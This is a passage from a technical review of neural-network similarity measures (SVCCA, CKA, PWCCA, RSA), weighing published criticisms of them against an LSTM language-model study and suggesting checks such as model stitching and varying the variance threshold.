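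| Random guessing (approximate) | 11% | 8% |

On the image classifiers, the CCA measures did no better than guessing, and changing SVCCA's threshold did not help. One likely reason is that the layers have many units relative to the number of images. If every position in an image counts as a separate unit, the first layer has 16,384 units for 50,000 training images. For two layers of this size, the formula for independent noise gives a largest chance correlation of about 0.94. The layers also differ in size, so chance raises some scores more than others.

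All the transformer sublayers had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens. Saphra and Lopez's study is much closer to this transformer comparison, so the failure on image classifiers is a poor reason to reject their results.

Each layer of their own network was also more similar to the same layer of a second language model than to the other layers of its own network. With only three layers, this test is easier to pass than matching 12 sublayers.

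### Whether the scores follow changes in function

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that do not (specificity). They tested linear CKA, PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to fit another as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

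A test of specificity compared BERT models that differed only in their starting weights. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA separated the layers better.

Saphra and Lopez found the reverse with SVCCA, and the difference in architecture may explain why. Each BERT layer adds its output to a copy of its input, so neighbouring layers have much in common. The equations Saphra and Lopez give for their LSTM include no such connections. The PWCCA result in BERT therefore does not show that starting weights dominate SVCCA scores in a small LSTM.

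To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues removed the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They recorded how many they had to remove before the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two models with different starting weights. They used a probe for positive or negative sentiment to measure how much usable information had been lost by then. The probe's accuracy on the intact layer was 80 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

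| Measure | Components removed before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues did not test SVCCA, but its score can be worked out from the formula. Removing components leaves a smaller set of directions, all of which are still in the original layer, so every canonical correlation between the two sets is 1. If SVCCA divides the sum of these correlations by the number of directions kept in the smaller set, the score stays at 1 however many components are removed.

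This matters for curves that compare a layer with its own final state. Suppose h2 has 30 directions at epoch 5, all of them among the 120 it has at the end. SVCCA gives a similarity of 1, although the layer still has to add 90 directions. A layer that grows by adding directions will look settled earlier than one that replaces them. h2 could therefore appear to settle before h1 even if h2 still had more to learn. Plotting the number of directions kept at each checkpoint would test this explanation.

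The researchers then measured the rank correlation between differences in each score and differences in function. A correlation of 1 would mean that both always ranked the models in the same order.

| What varied between BERT models | Function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting weights and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
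| Starting weights and components removed | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Accuracy on sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

No measure does best on every test. The fourth row also weakens the specificity test. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed behaved differently on unusual sentences, and PWCCA tracked those differences best, so some of its sensitivity to random seeds is useful.

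The first three rows use probe accuracy as the correct answer. Saphra and Lopez distrusted probes, so they could reasonably reject a test that favors measures that agree with probes. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, acknowledges that similarity has no single ground truth. It instead tests whether differences in score correspond to differences in the models' predictions, and whether a measure can separate groups of models that the researchers trained to differ.

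Model stitching tests function more directly. It connects the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer, then checks whether the combined network still works. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that connections that preserve performance can still produce a large drop in CKA. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also found that, in image networks, CKA could differ substantially from similarity measured by stitching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) applied the sensitivity and specificity tests to direct matching, which fits one layer's activations to another's without using the task loss.

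*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such disagreements. It studies representational similarity analysis (RSA), which builds a table of similarities between all pairs of inputs for each network and then correlates the two tables. Activity irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison and make two networks look very different even if they perform the same function. The paper proves analogous results for linear CKA.

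Stitching would suit Saphra and Lopez's question about h1. A researcher could pass h1 from an early checkpoint through a trained linear map into the second LSTM layer of the finished model. If the predictions were nearly as good as the finished model's, h1 would already contain most of what the second layer needs, regardless of its SVCCA score.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) continued training an image classifier with an extra loss term that pushed the CKA scores between its layers towards chosen values, while another term kept its outputs the same.

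The original network had an accuracy of 85.9 per cent. Raising the similarity between all its layers left accuracy at 85.5 per cent, and lowering it left accuracy at 85.4. Networks altered to make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword all had an accuracy of at least 85.3 per cent. In one of the altered networks, training had moved some images of a single class far from the rest.

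A theorem explains why this works. Take a copy of a layer and move some of its data points a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{d}$$

Here $s$ is the share of points in the smaller group, $\bar{x}_S$ is that group's average in the original layer, and $d$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the layer uses. In a layer of 200 units, $d$ cannot exceed 200, so moving one token of average size out of 191,000 far enough reduces CKA to at most about 0.00007, although the other 190,999 tokens have not moved relative to one another.

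Mean CCA would barely change, because at least 199 of the 200 canonical correlations would remain 1. But the direction of the move would eventually hold more than 99 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA under the variance rule would keep only that direction. Its score for a typical token would then fall to about 0.03.

This is unlikely to have happened in the recurrent layers, because the value of every hidden unit lies between −1 and 1, so a single token cannot move far enough to dominate the variance. Embedding values have no such limit, and the vector of one very common word can fill several per cent of the rows. If training moved the vector for "the" or the comma far from the others, the SVCCA score could change sharply even if the rest of the vocabulary changed little. Repeating the embedding comparison with each word counted only once would reveal any such effect.

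Davari and colleagues tested only image networks, and ordinary training does not try to reach a target CKA score. They say they do not intend to cast doubt on earlier work that used CKA. Their results show that a given CKA score does not guarantee a given behaviour, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces misleading scores.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Shared inputs can make even random networks look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) made two nearly random networks by adding heavy random noise to the weights of an image classifier. CKA between their first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on related images, although the second pair should have much more in common.

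Their correction uses a table of similarities between the raw inputs. Let $K$ be the table of similarities within a layer and $K^0$ the table for the inputs. For each network, the method subtracts the part of $K$ that a linear regression on $K^0$ can predict:

$$dK = K - \hat{\alpha} K^0$$

It then removes any negative eigenvalues to make each result a valid similarity table, and computes CKA from the corrected tables. The score for the two random networks fell from 0.99 to 0.43, and the score for the trained pair fell from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected.

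That example used only 20 images, which may also have inflated the original scores. In a larger experiment, which gives better evidence, Cui and colleagues checked how often a measure rated two trained image networks as significantly more similar than random ones. In the fourth block of layers, ordinary CKA succeeded for none or 28 per cent of the pairs, depending on how they made the random networks. Corrected CKA succeeded for every pair. Neither version worked in the deepest blocks.

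They also tested a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, after fine-tuning separate copies on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. Copies trained on languages more like English should have stayed closer to the original model. CKA tended to put the languages in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.36 with the expected order. The correction raised the correlation to 0.92. It helped much less when they used similarity to predict accuracy on distorted images, raising the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

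This problem matters more for the tagger comparisons than the manipulation of CKA does, because the language model and every tagger read the same words. Suppose we compare the language model with a part-of-speech tagger and a topic tagger, and SVCCA keeps 50 directions each time. In both comparisons, 20 directions mostly identify the current word and have correlations of 0.9. The other 30 have correlations of 0.3 with the part-of-speech tagger and 0.1 with the topic tagger. The overall scores are 0.54 and 0.42. The shared words raise both scores, so the threefold difference in the other 30 directions looks much smaller.

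Shared inputs may also raise the part-of-speech score more than the topic score, because a topic tagger can discard much of the information about the current word. The shuffled-label baseline cannot correct for this difference.

Cui and colleagues did not correct SVCCA, but a similar adjustment is simple for text. A researcher could subtract each word's average hidden state from all the hidden states for that word, then run SVCCA on what remains. The result would measure how similarly two networks respond to context beyond the current word. Nothing would remain in the embedding layer. Removing the influence of earlier words would require a more complex regression.

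The test text was the same at every epoch, so shared inputs alone do not easily explain why topic similarity kept rising. They could contribute only if the language model changed how much of its hidden state it used for recent words. The adjusted curves would show whether the late rise remains after the adjustment.

### Simple and early features take up more variance

The 99 per cent rule assumes that directions with little variance matter less. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several features whose importance they controlled.

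In the simplest experiment, a small feedforward network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly. Each of these two features determined exactly one output, so neither mattered more to the task.

In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature only about 5 per cent, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Representation biases*. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

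The order of learning explained part of this gap. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on but not both, or it can check for each input being on alone. These methods produce different patterns of activity, and no linear map fully converts one into the other. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all these patterns, the gap disappeared.

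Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. But some image networks with skip connections favoured shape, the hardest feature to learn, and in transformer encoders a feature of sentence structure took up the most variance. With dropout, the Adam optimiser could produce a slight bias towards hard features by the end of training. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which Saphra and Lopez used with dropout, kept the usual bias towards easy features. Lampinen and colleagues did not test LSTMs.

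The follow-up paper shows how this can distort comparisons. Under RSA, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another experiment, networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs.

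The same pattern could appear when a language model is compared with taggers. If the model represented part of speech early and strongly, and topic later and more weakly, it might look much more similar to the part-of-speech tagger than to the topic tagger, even if both properties were equally easy to decode. The difference in height between the two similarity curves would then be a poor measure of how well the model had learned each property.

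The timing could also be misleading. Suppose ten directions carry topic information and each has 0.08 per cent of the variance, while every other direction has more. Together they have 0.8 per cent, so the variance rule drops them all. If each later grows to 0.3 per cent, the rule can drop only three of them. Similarity to the topic tagger could then rise even if an unpenalised linear probe could have predicted the topic equally well at both checkpoints.

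SVCCA is less exposed to this bias than RSA or CKA in one respect, because it gives equal weight to every direction that passes the threshold. A feature with 5 per cent of the variance, like the hard feature in the simple experiment, would usually pass at least in part. The bias matters most for features spread over many weak directions, and nobody has measured whether topic is such a feature in an LSTM.

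Running the tagger comparison with several thresholds would be a direct check. If topic similarity rose at the same epochs whether SVCCA kept 90, 99 or 99.9 per cent of the variance, the threshold would be an unlikely explanation. Mean CCA would provide another check because it has no threshold, and 191,000 tokens are enough to keep chance correlations fairly low.

### Recurrent networks with similar dynamics but different geometry

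In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested SVCCA on recurrent networks. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using LSTMs and three other designs. The tasks were to remember three binary values, to produce a sine wave of a given frequency, and to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

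The researchers studied how a network solved its task by looking for fixed points, which are hidden states that stay almost the same from one step to the next when the input is constant. In the memory task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three binary values. Other fixed points were unstable and directed the network from one memory to another when an input changed. The researchers made a graph of these points and the routes between them for each network, then compared the graphs.

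The graphs were very similar across designs in the memory task, but SVCCA grouped the networks by design and activation function, and CKA grouped them in much the same way. The networks had found a common solution but arranged it differently, so a low SVCCA score did not mean that they solved the task differently. The solutions were less alike in the signal-adding task. The simplest design stored the running total along one direction, while LSTMs and other gated networks spread it over several, and the fixed points still differed somewhat by activation function.

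Differences in design are a smaller problem for Saphra and Lopez, because their language model and taggers are all LSTMs. But the tasks and the number of layers still differ, so the low score for topic could arise because the language model and the topic tagger encode the same information differently.

A high score may not be the result of training. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, in the signal-adding task, SVCCA could rate an untrained network and a trained one as more similar than two trained networks with different activation functions. They used simple recurrent networks, not LSTMs, but their result suggests that the tagger study needs another baseline, because its curves begin after one full epoch. Comparing each trained tagger with the language model at its random starting weights would show how much of the early similarity to the part-of-speech tagger comes from training.

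### Which criticisms apply to SVCCA

The table separates what researchers tested from what their results imply for SVCCA. "Applies" means the problem can occur, not that it occurred in Saphra and Lopez's network.

| Problem | Tested on | Consequence for SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| CCA measures fail to match layers | Image networks; absent in translation transformers | Applies when layers are very wide; unlikely with 191,000 tokens |
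| PWCCA responds more to starting weights than to depth | BERT | Not tested; Saphra and Lopez found the reverse in an LSTM |
| Linear CKA misses the removal of weak components | BERT | Applies more strongly if SVCCA divides by the smaller number of directions |
| A few distant points change linear CKA | Image networks and artificial data | Applies under the variance rule, mainly to embeddings |
| Training can steer CKA without affecting accuracy | Image networks | Not tested |
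| Shared inputs raise CKA and RSA | Image networks and one multilingual transformer | Probably applies, but needs a different correction |
| Simple or early features take up more variance | Feedforward and image networks, transformers | Applies at the threshold; above it, only CKA and RSA favour strong directions |
| Geometry differs while dynamics agree | Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on non-language tasks | Applies directly |

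A test designed for LSTM language models could address several of these problems. As in *ReSi*, the models would be built to differ in a known way. A researcher could train copies of the language model with an extra output that predicts the article's topic, adding it at the start of training in some copies and at epoch 25 in the others. If SVCCA tracks learning, similarity to a separate topic tagger should rise early in the first group and soon after epoch 25 in the second. Varying the weight of the extra task would also show how much topic information a layer needs before the score changes.
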